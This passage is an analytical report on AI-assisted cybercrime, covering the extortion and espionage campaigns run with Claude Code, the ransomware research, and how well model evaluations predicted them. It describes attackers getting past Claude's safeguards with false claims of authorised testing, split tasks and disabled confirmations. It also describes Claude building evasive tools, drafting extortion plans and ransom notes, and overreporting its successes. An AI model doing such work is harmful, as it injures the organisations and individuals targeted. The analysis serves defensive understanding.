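Anthropic also tested whether its models would agree to help with crime. In one test it gave Claude Code openly malicious requests, such as writing ransomware. Sonnet 4, which was available to both attackers, refused 80 per cent of them. It refused almost 99 per cent with two extra safeguards that Anthropic was using in the live product by September. But the extortionist had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic wants its models to help with genuine security work, and in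 the same series of tests it counted refusals of defensive requests as failures. The high refusal rate for openly malicious requests is therefore weak evidence of how Claude would respond to an attacker who lies about the purpose of the work.

### Whether Anthropic alluded to the espionage campaign

Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 card about two weeks after it detected the espionage campaign. The card's chapters on misuse and hacking do not mention a live operation. The company may not yet have understood what it had found, or may not have wanted to reveal an open investigation.

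In the companion post, dated 3 October on its website, Anthropic argued that AI had reached an inflection point in cybersecurity and cited two cases of misuse as evidence. One was the extortion campaign. The other was an espionage operation against telecommunications infrastructure by an attacker with the characteristics of a Chinese state hacking group. This operation probably predates the similar-sounding campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November. In August, Anthropic had used nearly identical words to describe an attacker who spent nine months targeting Vietnamese infrastructure, including major telecommunications providers.

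The post is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's verdict from around the same time. According to Anthropic, the extortionist had used Claude for work that would previously have taken a whole team. Irregular thought a newer, better model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled hacker. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic and Irregular had different kinds of help in mind. Irregular tested whether the model could solve problems that are hard for people, whereas the extortionist needed a lot of fairly ordinary work done quickly.

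### The British government's forecast

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how attackers would behave rather than assessing a particular model. Its report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, draws on classified intelligence as well as public and industry sources.

The NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. Skilled people would have to stay involved, but they would almost certainly keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack. The NCSC expected this "human-machine teaming" to make intrusions harder to detect and track. It also expected most groups other than the most capable states to adapt commercial and open-source models, and skilled criminals to concentrate on getting around those models' safeguards. It judged that attackers were almost certainly already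 using AI to process stolen data. It expected that AI would generally make existing methods faster and more common rather than create new ones.

This describes both campaigns rather well. In each, people used a commercial model, got past its safeguards and had it apply familiar techniques at high speed. The prediction about human involvement has also remained accurate. Anthropic found in September 2026 that attackers were giving AI much more autonomy, but that people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

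The NCSC was less accurate about who would benefit. It expected only highly capable states to realise the full potential of AI in advanced operations in the near term, while novices would improve from a low base and mostly carry out opportunistic attacks. In the cases that Anthropic described in 2026, a hacktivist and several individual criminals each sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The NCSC had allowed for such errors by warning that technical surprise was likely.

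Like Anthropic's verdicts, the NCSC's headline forecast was difficult to disprove, because an attack in which people made a handful of decisions and AI did everything else would not have been fully automated. But the NCSC also made specific predictions about how attackers would use AI in the meantime, and a company could have used those to plan.

### Whether the assessments understated the models

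On 13 November, the day Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, a commenter on an online forum argued that system cards understated what AI models could do. The Sonnet 4.5 card had implied that such an operation was not yet possible, but attackers had carried one out with an older model. The commenter feared that if developers could miss this, they could also miss more dangerous abilities in later models.

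One respondent agreed that Sonnet 4.5 was probably incapable of advanced operations but disputed that this offered much protection, arguing that the public hacking tools the spies used are not hard to learn and that a model able to run them competently can already do damage. Another noted that Anthropic had detected the campaign before it published the card, and suggested that the company might have decided the campaign was not "mostly autonomous". That respondent still thought the card understated the model's abilities.

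Whether the red teamers were right depends on what they meant by "mostly autonomous", which Anthropic did not define. The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign. If an operation is mostly autonomous when the model carries out most of the steps, the red teamers were wrong. If it must run without people making the important decisions, they may have been right. The campaign's use of old techniques does not make their assessment correct, because they had reported that the model could do neither mostly autonomous operations nor advanced ones.

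Anthropic had also claimed, and repeated in May, that a model must do consistently well on exploitation puzzles to be of meaningful help. This proved less accurate. Neither Claude 4 model came close to that standard, yet by Anthropic's own account attackers got a great deal of help from models of this generation. Anthropic wrongly assumed that an attacker needs a model mainly to break into well-written software. Much of an intrusion consists of scanning for known flaws, trying stolen passwords and reading through files, and a model can help with all of that even if it is mediocre at writing exploits.

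Neither campaign was a catastrophe, so the earlier conclusions about catastrophic risk still hold. But Anthropic also had evidence about lesser harms. In the Claude 4 card, it noted that web applications are the largest target for large-scale cybercrime and that even a moderate success rate could really help a novice. Opus 4 solved all 11 easy web tasks, yet Anthropic did not draw the obvious inference in the card that the model could make ordinary cybercrime easier. In its August threat report, after the extortion campaign, Anthropic acknowledged a need for new ways to evaluate cyber threats, because a complex attack no longer implied a sophisticated attacker.

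Judging a model without the people and software that attackers would add is partly to blame. Anthropic did consider such software, but it set aside Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success with the Incalmo toolkit because Incalmo worked only in the simulations. Others could still build a more general toolkit, and the spies had a working framework by September. Anthropic wrote in November that it had expected the models' abilities to keep growing, and that what stood out was how fast this had happened at scale.

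The bigger omission is that the tests left out human operators. When Sonnet 4 created a folder and then lost track of its purpose, the attempt failed because nobody was there to correct it. A hacker watching the screen could have done so with one sentence. The weakness that Irregular and Anthropic emphasised most, losing track of the task after a setback, is among the easiest for a person to correct, so tests of a model working alone will exaggerate how much that weakness protects potential victims. For biological weapons, Anthropic ran a trial in May to measure how much better people performed with the model's help, but it reported no such trial for hacking.

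## The data extortion campaign, from scanning to ransom note

Anthropic attributes the data extortion campaign, which it tracks as GTG-2002, to one criminal. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the attacker was outside the United States, according to Gizmodo. The attacker used Claude Code to break into organisations and help steal their files, then to sort the files, work out how much to demand and write the threats. Ransomware gangs usually encrypt their victims' files, but this attacker threatened to publish them instead.

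### The standing instructions

The operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, the same collection of hacking tools that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had given their models. In a file of standing instructions, the operator falsely told the agent that the work was network security testing under official support contracts. The file also contained attack methods and rules for ranking targets, so the operator did not have to repeat any of this in each session.

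Anthropic's report includes simulated versions of this file, a session summary, a profit plan and ransom notes, with most details blanked out. The simulated instruction file contains a request for replies in Russian, a list of ways to steal credentials from Windows networks and seven steps to follow in each new network. If it resembles the original, the operator already knew how an intrusion works. That would fit Klein's remark to The Verge, quoted by OODA Loop, that a sophisticated attacker can now do alone what might have taken a team.

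Klein also said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Anthropic describes the instruction file as only a guide to the operator's preferences and says Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

### From the first scan to the stolen files

The agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways that remote workers connect through, such as the one at Harbour Dental Supplies. It wrote programs that collected information about the systems it found and sorted the results by country and technology. Anthropic says the agent identified vulnerable systems with "high success rates" but gives no figures. The operator chose victims opportunistically, based on these scans and public information. In the simulated session summary, the operator has the agent connect to several organisations, abandons some companies and concentrates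 on a government financial institution. This suggests a person made the final choice of target.

Anthropic reports that, inside a network, the agent looked for servers that check passwords or hold databases, and extracted several sets of login details. It also advised the operator during the break-in on how to gain higher privileges and move to other machines. Anthropic does not specify which commands the operator typed. According to the simulated summary, the operator had disabled confirmations, in which case the agent would not have stopped to ask permission at each step.

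The operator also wanted tools that antivirus software would not recognise. Claude disguised an existing tunnelling program, which carries an attacker's traffic into and out of a network, and wrote a new one. When the first disguises failed, it came up with others, such as making malicious programs look like Microsoft programs.

The agent then extracted data from several organisations, including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. It took social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by American arms-export rules. Anthropic does not say whether the operator reviewed the agent's choice of data before the agent copied it.

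### Sorting the records and setting a price

A thief who has copied a company's files still has to find out what is in them. According to SANS, a security training organisation, ransomware groups used to have "data warehouse managers" for this, and AI can now do in hours what used to take weeks. In the extortion campaign, Claude extracted thousands of records about individuals, including their addresses, finances and medical details, and organised them so the operator could profit from them.

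Claude also analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. Extortionists commonly base their demands on information from business databases such as Crunchbase or ZoomInfo, according to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), a quarterly report from an American security firm. This operator had the victims' own financial records. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin but were occasionally higher.

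For each victim, Claude drew up what Anthropic calls a "profit plan". The simulated example is for an organisation that receives donations. It starts with a list of what the attacker has: the budget, cash and investments, the salaries in each department, and the donors' contact details and giving histories. It then offers four ways to make money:

- Blackmail the organisation by threatening to disclose salaries, sell the donors' data or report it to regulators.
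- Sell the donor list and financial documents to other criminals.
- Blackmail major donors individually by threatening to reveal their donations.
- Start with the organisation, blackmail donors at the same time, and sell the data if the organisation does not pay.

The plan gives the estimated chance that direct blackmail would succeed and the calculated revenue from the other options. It recommends approaching the organisation first. Planning like this lets an attacker profit from data that has little resale value. Few criminals would pay for a list of a charity's salaries, but the charity might pay to keep it private.

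Claude used the same information in the ransom notes, which appeared when victims' machines started up. The notes gave exact financial figures and employee numbers, set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours with increasing penalties, and contained threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. In a simulated note to a defence contractor, the attacker threatens to send the stolen information to export-control agencies, tax authorities, competitors and newspapers. The attacker also warns that the company could lose its defence contracts and presents the six-figure demand as a fraction of its potential losses. Claude's simulated advice on the government institution is to emphasise regulatory penalties, political consequences and the risk to its operating licence.

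Because the published documents are simulated, they show the kind of work Claude did but not its quality. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the estimates in the profit plans had any basis. The demands were at least plausible, since by GuidePoint Security's count the ransomware group Qilin received 65 payments averaging about $413,000 in the first half of 2025. But Qilin also encrypts victims' files, which gives them another reason to pay.

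Anthropic also does not say how much of Claude's writing the operator changed. The simulated note misspells "important", a mistake Claude is unlikely to make. The operator may have retyped part of the original, or Anthropic's staff may have introduced the error.

### The number of victims and the money

Anthropic's report says the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in the previous month. Its public announcement, quoted in Schneier's *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, says the attacker "targeted" at least 17. The Japan Times (2025) reported without qualification that the scheme had "impacted" at least 17. An attacker can target an organisation without stealing anything from it, so 17 is not a count of confirmed thefts. If the operation lasted over three months, as Gizmodo says, Anthropic's count may leave out earlier victims.

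It is unclear how many victims paid or how much money the operator made. Ransom payments have become less common in general. Coveware, a company that handles ransom cases, found that payment rates reached a historic low in the last quarter of 2025, according to Google Cloud. The ransomware group Qilin listed 659 victims in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier, but GuidePoint Security counted only 43 payments to it, down from 65. In GuidePoint's experience, victims are most willing to pay when an attacker has destroyed their backups and they have no other way to recover, which is not the case when an extortionist only copies files.

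Anthropic's analysts found the campaign through ad hoc threat hunting, searching for misuse rather than responding to a routine alert. The company banned the accounts and began developing a classifier to detect this type of activity automatically.

### Other attackers in Anthropic's report

A Chinese attacker used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst in the nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure. Claude wrote scanning tools, helped to crack passwords and planned lateral movement. The attacker appears to have compromised telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Claude was involved in 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics, but Anthropic describes it as an assistant in this campaign. In the extortion campaign, it was also an "active operator" on the victims' networks.

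GTG-5004, a criminal based in the UK, used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thinks this person could not have programmed the encryption without help. Claude's role ended once the ransomware was sold, and the buyers had to find victims and collect ransoms themselves.

In a third case from 2025, a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to make sense of stolen data, as the extortionist did. The forum member connected Claude to logs from malware that steals information from people's computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited into categories and ranked them by frequency, which gave the criminal a profile of the victim's interests and habits.

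### An academic experiment with ransomware

The program that the security company ESET (2025) announced in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware was a research prototype from New York University's engineering school, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explained. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files people upload, and named it PromptLock. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers caused the confusion by uploading it there themselves without indicating that it was academic work. ESET updated its announcement on 3 September.

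PromptLock is therefore not evidence of what criminals were doing at the time, but the experiment behind it provides figures for some of the tasks Claude performed for the extortionist.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains instructions in ordinary English instead of ready-made malicious code. When it runs on a victim's machine, it sends the instructions to a language model, which writes the code for each task. The program runs the code and has the model check whether it worked. If it failed, the model gets feedback and tries again.

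The attack has four phases. The program first gathers information about the machine and lists the user's files. The model then identifies the sensitive files and tries to read them. Next it decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes code to do so. Finally, it writes a ransom note. Nobody intervenes after the program starts. The researchers worded each request to look legitimate, and the model is never given the whole plan.

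Researchers tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, on a Windows personal computer, a company server and a small computer that represented an industrial controller. For each machine they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files. Each set included ten sensitive files, such as tax returns, staff records and passwords.

| Task | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
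| Gathering information about the machine | 90–100% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Listing the files | 100% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Identifying sensitive files | 63% of files | 69% of files |
| Reading their contents | 90–100% of runs | 10–40% of runs |
| Stealing files from the personal computer | 50% of runs | 70% of runs |
| Encrypting files on the server | 80% of runs | 90% of runs |
| Destroying files on the controller | 90% of runs | 100% of runs |
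| Writing a ransom note | 100% of runs | 100% of runs |

The models were much better at recognising private documents than technical ones. They identified 78 and 83 per cent of the sensitive files on the personal computer but only 38 and 48 per cent on the controller, where some important files contained equipment settings. Finding medical records and bank details for extortion is therefore easier for them than finding technical files.

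Raz and colleagues also report per-run success rates for identifying sensitive files. In the table, I give the share of files found instead.

Those success rates do not fit the file counts. The researchers say that a run succeeded only if the model found all ten files, yet they report that the larger model succeeded in every run on the controller, where it found fewer than half of the files.

The larger model usually refused to read the files because they were private, but it still wrote a ransom note every time. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the note was not personalised because of this refusal, although they report elsewhere that the models consistently personalised their notes. The 100 per cent score for notes is therefore generous. The researchers judged the notes by reading them, did not test whether they would persuade anyone to pay, and left negotiation and payment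 out of the experiment.

A full run used about 23,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which the researchers say would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. They argue that such low costs could make it profitable to attack small victims that gangs used to ignore. But the $0.70 covers one already infected machine with a few hundred files. It does not include the cost of breaking in, sorting a whole company's data or negotiating with the victim.

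### Extortion groups that analyse what they steal

Some criminal groups have also automated the negotiations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* describes a chatbot that the ransomware group GLOBAL offered its affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with its software. The chatbot could keep negotiating in different languages and time zones when no human was available, and affiliates could monitor the conversation or take over. One demand was 9.5 bitcoin, then worth about $1 million. ISACA, a professional association, has since described the group as defunct.

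The most detailed example from 2026 is FulcrumSec, a group that steals data without encrypting it. During one negotiation, it explained to the victim step by step how to link people's identities across several complicated databases. GuidePoint Security infers that FulcrumSec used a language model, because the analysis was beyond the group's usual ability and the group had little time. A member with database expertise could perhaps have done this analysis without one. The message that GuidePoint published is a re-creation.

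FulcrumSec's statements support the inference. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that the group claimed to have stolen 700,717 files from the pharmaceutical company Novo Nordisk and used a team of AI agents to analyse the company's private AI models. It initially demanded $25 million. After an earlier theft from the technology company Avnet, the group claimed to have paid for ChatGPT's summary of the stolen data with Avnet's OpenAI key. Criminals have a reason to exaggerate such claims, since they want the victim to believe they understand what they have taken.

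Other groups use AI to make legal threats. The ransomware group DragonForce claims to have lawyers on staff, but GuidePoint Security believes the "lawyer" is a language model. Snape (2026), in *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, interviewed lawyers at the firm Kennedys who had recently begun to see AI-generated reports on victims' legal risks. One report cited the maximum possible penalties without considering what kind of data the attackers had stolen. The lawyers said the tactic was not yet widespread and that they could not tell whether attackers had all the documents they described.

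Mistakes of this kind matter less in extortion than in hacking, because an inaccurate threat can still work if the victim believes it until the deadline, while an exploit with a serious error fails.

The group TITAN advertises a tool for work very similar to what the extortionist had Claude do. *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper, reports the group's claims, citing the security firm Positive Technologies. The tool supposedly sorts documents by confidentiality, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom the victim could pay, processing up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour. Black Kite's *AI and Ransomware* describes TITAN's claims as unverified. In leaked chats, members of The Gentlemen, one of the most active ransomware groups of 2026, discussed using their own models for similar work, but that does not show that they built the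 models.

AI has not always helped attackers make money. Uren describes one hacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies with AI assistance and another, in Ethiopia, who hacked at least 14 companies. Both struggled to profit from their access. JADEPUFFER, an extortion operation run by an AI agent, encrypted files without keeping the keys, so victims could not have recovered them. The payment address in its ransom note was an example from Bitcoin's documentation.

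Uren contrasts these cases with FulcrumSec and DragonForce, which have experience of extortion and have sometimes been paid. AI may therefore be more useful for extortion when the people using it already have that experience. The operator of the 2025 campaign used Claude for both hacking and extortion, but without payment records it is impossible to tell whether the extortion worked.

Ransomware groups also continue to use AI for intrusions. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind Aur0ra gave agents stolen credentials and let them move through victims' networks. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack from the same year that a human and an AI agent carried out together.

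### Why the hacking tests did not cover this work

The puzzles and simulated networks ended once the model had obtained the flag or the data. The extortionist still had to make money from the stolen data. Scores on these tests therefore did not directly measure whether a model could sort stolen records, choose a ransom or write a convincing threat.

These tasks mostly require ordinary reading and writing skills. People already used Claude to summarise accounts, organise documents and adapt letters to different readers, so it was predictable that criminals would use AI in the same way, and the NCSC had forecast that they would.

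A special test could have helped show how much time a model saves an extortionist, or whether it makes small organisations worth attacking. The models' general ability to read and write, which nobody doubted, does not show either. *Ransomware 3.0* covers part of this gap by measuring how many sensitive files a model finds. Evaluators could also give a model the accounts of an invented company and compare its proposed ransom with an experienced negotiator's estimate. Testing the threats would be harder, because volunteers who know they are in an experiment have little reason to be frightened.

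The work is also difficult to block because many steps in a profit plan look harmless on their own, unlike the openly malicious requests in Anthropic's refusal tests. A charity's fundraiser might also ask Claude to list the largest donors and what each has given.

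## The espionage campaign, stage by stage

The operators of the espionage campaign, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-1002, chose roughly 30 organisations and then had Claude look for a way into each, whereas the extortionist robbed whichever organisations turned out to be vulnerable. Most of the espionage attempts failed. In the few that succeeded, Claude explored the victim's internal systems, collected login details and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service, while people decided whether it should go on to the next stage.

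### Detection and disclosure

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that tests models for dangerous abilities, explained how at a congressional hearing on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said Anthropic runs several automated systems that look for suspicious use of Claude, including hacking classifiers and YARA rules, a pattern-matching method that security analysts normally use to recognise malicious software. One of these systems raised an alarm, and human investigators took over.

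This was an improvement on the extortion campaign, which Anthropic's analysts had found through ad hoc searches. Graham did not say whether the classifier the company began developing after that campaign was the system that caught the spies.

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, so that activity began around the start of September at the earliest. Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the attackers had used a private network to hide where their traffic came from, falsely told Claude the work was legitimate security testing, and split it into parts that looked innocuous on their own. In his written testimony, he added that they had spread these parts over many accounts.

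The investigation took another ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so the attackers may have kept some accounts for part of that time. The company used Claude to analyse much of the data, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. The ten days started in mid-September, so Anthropic had probably mapped the campaign by the time it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, but the model's system card did not mention it.

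Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November and corrected its announcement a day later. It had given the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower but still faster than a person can type commands.

### Targets and confirmed intrusions

The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic has not named any of them. It confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions", and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at no more than four. Anthropic told the newspaper that the attackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

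Some journalists counted the targets as victims. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) described an operation to spy on and steal data from about 30 targets, but its opening did not mention that most attempts had failed. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is otherwise careful, but begins by mistakenly claiming that Anthropic had reported breaches at 30 or more organisations. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* correctly reported that about 30 organisations were attacked and several were breached.

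At the hearing, Magaziner called the campaign an attack on American organisations. Graham's written testimony describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may be American, but Anthropic has not said so.

The company has revealed a little more about the successful intrusions. In November it said the attackers had gained access to "major technology corporations and government agencies". Taken literally, the plurals mean at least two of each, which would account for all four intrusions. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the attackers had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in multiple countries. These may be the same victims described differently, since governments often class large technology providers as critical infrastructure.

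The handful of successful intrusions includes only those that Anthropic could confirm. Anthropic had to work from Claude's side of the campaign, and Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

Anthropic has not explained why the other attempts failed. Claude may have found no usable weakness, the targets' defences may have stopped it, or the account bans may have interrupted it. The first would suggest that Claude had limited skill, but failures caused by the bans would be almost no evidence of how skilled it was.

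Four successes in 30 is about 13 per cent, but a spy agency does not need a high success rate if it can attack many organisations cheaply. A small chance at each target adds up to a good chance of at least one success, as it does with repeated attempts at a test puzzle. However, the attackers cannot choose which attacks succeed, and breaking into a chemical manufacturer is a poor substitute if the agency wants access to a particular ministry.

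### Finding a way in

Anthropic divides the campaign into six stages. In the first, a human operator entered a target, such as an organisation or its network, into an attack framework that the group had built around Claude. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers launched their attacks "literally with the click of a button". The framework then assigned Claude to investigate several targets in parallel.

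Before the click, people chose which organisations to spy on and built the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system. Claude contributed little to this first stage.

In the second stage, reconnaissance, Claude catalogued the systems of the target the operator had entered, examined how users logged in to them and noted possible weaknesses. It used several tools, including one that let it operate a web browser. Claude kept the information about each target separate, and across the campaign it catalogued hundreds of services and other points of connection. It produced a list of each target's systems with a summary for the operators. Klein said that a person reviewed the list before Claude began testing those systems.

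Anthropic's account of this stage also includes some work that must have happened later. In one successful intrusion, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and identified its most valuable systems, including databases and the software that coordinated automated jobs, which it could hardly have done before it had a way in. The six stages are a convenient way to organise the campaign, but an intrusion could return to an earlier stage whenever Claude reached a new part of the network.

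In the third stage, Claude used the list to look for a weakness that would let the attackers in. Anthropic describes one sequence in which Claude found a flaw, researched how to exploit it, wrote code to do so and tested the code. It then reported the results to the operator, who took a few minutes to review them and approve the attack. Claude used the exploit to enter the network only after this approval. The next stage required this initial access and the operator's permission to continue.

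Claude wrote the exploit for this particular target, but Graham testified that the campaign involved no fundamentally novel methods of attack. The tools were mostly open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic had said in May that the most dangerous hacking would probably require expert skill at finding unknown flaws. The attackers got into several important organisations without any sign of such skill.

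### From the first machine to the data

In the fourth stage, Claude collected credentials by querying services inside the network and extracting certificates, which are files that prove a user's or program's identity, from the settings of other software. It then tried them on databases, logging servers and other internal systems. This produced a map of which credentials opened which systems and how much access each gave.

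The attackers needed the map to move laterally, because a stolen password is of little use to someone who does not know where it works. Matching credentials to systems is slow, repetitive work for a person, and Claude did it without detailed direction.

Anthropic's account leaves it unclear how often Claude needed permission at this point. In one passage, Anthropic lists using stolen credentials for lateral movement among the decisions that humans had to authorise. In another, it says humans only reviewed the credentials and approved access to particularly sensitive systems. Under the second description, Claude could have moved through much of a network before anyone had to approve a step.

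The fifth stage was to extract data and assess its value. In the attack on one technology company, the operators directed Claude to query databases and other systems, pick out proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. The extortionist had also used Claude to sort stolen files, but according to what the victims might pay to keep private.

In one example Anthropic gives, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out how it was organised, and copied account details and scrambled passwords. It identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a new account so the attackers could get back in. It then downloaded the results, ranked them and wrote a summary. A person reviewed the summary and approved the final selection of data to take.

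Claude downloaded the results to what Anthropic calls a "local system" before the operator approved the final selection. If that system was on the victim's network, the operator could still have prevented the theft, but if it belonged to the attackers, the data had already left and the operator was only choosing what to keep. MITRE adopts the first interpretation and lists the step as Claude gathering data in one place before exfiltration.

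The attackers could also use the stolen accounts to get into more systems, so the fifth stage could lead back to the fourth. They could repeat this cycle until they had what they wanted or lost access.

### Records for other teams

Claude kept records throughout the campaign, and Anthropic counts this record-keeping as the sixth stage. The files listed the systems Claude had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, the methods it had used and how far each attack had progressed. They let an operator resume work after an interruption or pass it to a colleague. Some of Claude's work continued over several days, and the operators did not have to reconstruct earlier sessions by hand.

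Anthropic also found evidence suggesting that the group handed its access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted. Claude's records contained the information those teams would need about how to get back into the network, which systems they could reach and what the first team had already taken.

If the handover took place, it limited what Anthropic's account bans achieved. The bans stopped those users from directing Claude, but could not remove accounts Claude had created on victims' networks or invalidate stolen passwords. The victims had to do that themselves, so Anthropic's notifications to them may have mattered more than the bans. Anthropic has not said what the other teams did with the access or whether the victims shut them out.

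### One intrusion in more detail

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published more details about one intrusion. The attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, as the extortionist had. During reconnaissance, Claude scanned dozens of internet-facing services. It exploited a flaw in a public web server that let outsiders send requests through the server to systems behind it.

Those systems were part of the victim's cloud environment, the computers and storage that an organisation rents from a provider and manages over a network. They were not supposed to accept commands from outsiders, but they accepted requests from the web server. Claude could therefore send commands through the server instead of breaking into each system from outside.

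Claude then searched the environment for credentials. It found private keys, which people and programs use to log in to other machines, and tokens that programs use to identify themselves to cloud services. It used these to move to other systems. Inside the network, it found administration pages, databases, logging servers and workflow automation software.

According to Guru and colleagues, Claude changed its approach when it encountered infrastructure it had not expected, such as a process for digitally signing software packages. By contrast, Irregular had observed in May that the Claude 4 models handled unexpected problems badly. Guru and colleagues do not describe what Claude changed, how many attempts it needed or whether an operator gave it a hint.

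Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal workflow records, along with documents about how the organisation's systems were built. The documents could have helped the attackers plan further intrusions into the same organisation. A person directed the final step, which was downloading the collection to the attackers' own machine. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that the operator kept control of the most consequential decisions.

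The case probably overlaps with the exploit example in Anthropic's November report. Both involve the same type of flaw, and in both Claude then found administration pages and cloud services behind the vulnerable system. If they are the same intrusion, a person also approved using the exploit at the beginning.

Guru and colleagues do not identify the victim or say what the workflow records contained. The number of records stolen is a poor measure of the damage, because software that runs automated jobs can generate thousands of them in ordinary use, and a few pages of product designs could be more useful to a spy.

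### Attribution and China's response

Anthropic's November report did not explain why the company blamed China. The Record and *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, both pointed this out. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but stated this as fact in the opening summary of its full report.

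Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal at the time that it based its attribution on the attackers' digital infrastructure and other clues. Within days, Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. Graham testified at the December hearing that there was technical evidence from the network the attackers had used to hide their traffic. This may be the strongest evidence, because an outsider would find it hard to imitate infrastructure known only to investigators and the original group. But hackers can share or rent such networks, and Anthropic has not published the details others would need to judge the overlap.

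The choice of targets is weaker evidence. Klein said it strongly matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, but many other governments would also like to know what large technology companies and foreign ministries are doing.

The attackers' working hours were another clue. Klein said they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham added that they stopped for lunch. These hours fit the Chinese working day, but several other places in Asia share China's time zone, and a careful group could fake its hours. The attackers also paused for a Chinese holiday, which narrows the possibilities. Neither Klein nor Graham named the holiday, so outsiders cannot check the pause against a calendar. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

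Together, these clues make a Chinese state group a plausible culprit. The infrastructure strengthens the case, since the targets and office hours alone would fit many groups in the region.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose Claude. She told CyberScoop that such a group could use its own models, whereas an American company with a strong security team was likely to notice what it was doing. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps to show Washington what they were capable of. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their efforts to hide their traffic and divide the work among many accounts.

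Graham's simpler explanation was that the attackers probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent. He used the campaign to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so his company had a policy interest in this explanation. It is still plausible, since the attacker who targeted Vietnamese infrastructure, whom Anthropic also linked to China, had already used Claude for nine months.

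Chinese officials rejected the accusation. On 14 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he did not know the report, but he criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposes hacking, according to The Star. A spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. Neither spokesman addressed specific evidence, and Anthropic's report gave none to support the accusation. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

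## What "80 to 90 percent" autonomous measures

In its full report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently" and that human operators contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Anthropic does not define "tactical work" or "effort" and has not published its calculation. The human share can be as low as 1 percent or close to 100, depending on whether one counts minutes, tasks or decisions.

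### Different versions of the figure

Tactical work is presumably the hands-on part of an intrusion, such as scanning, exploiting flaws, trying passwords and reading through data. Choosing targets and deciding how far to go would then be strategic. If Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, people did the rest of it and all the strategic work as well. Let $t$ be the tactical share of the total effort and $a$ Claude's share of the tactical work. The human share of the total effort is then

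$$h = (1 - t) + t(1 - a) = 1 - ta$$

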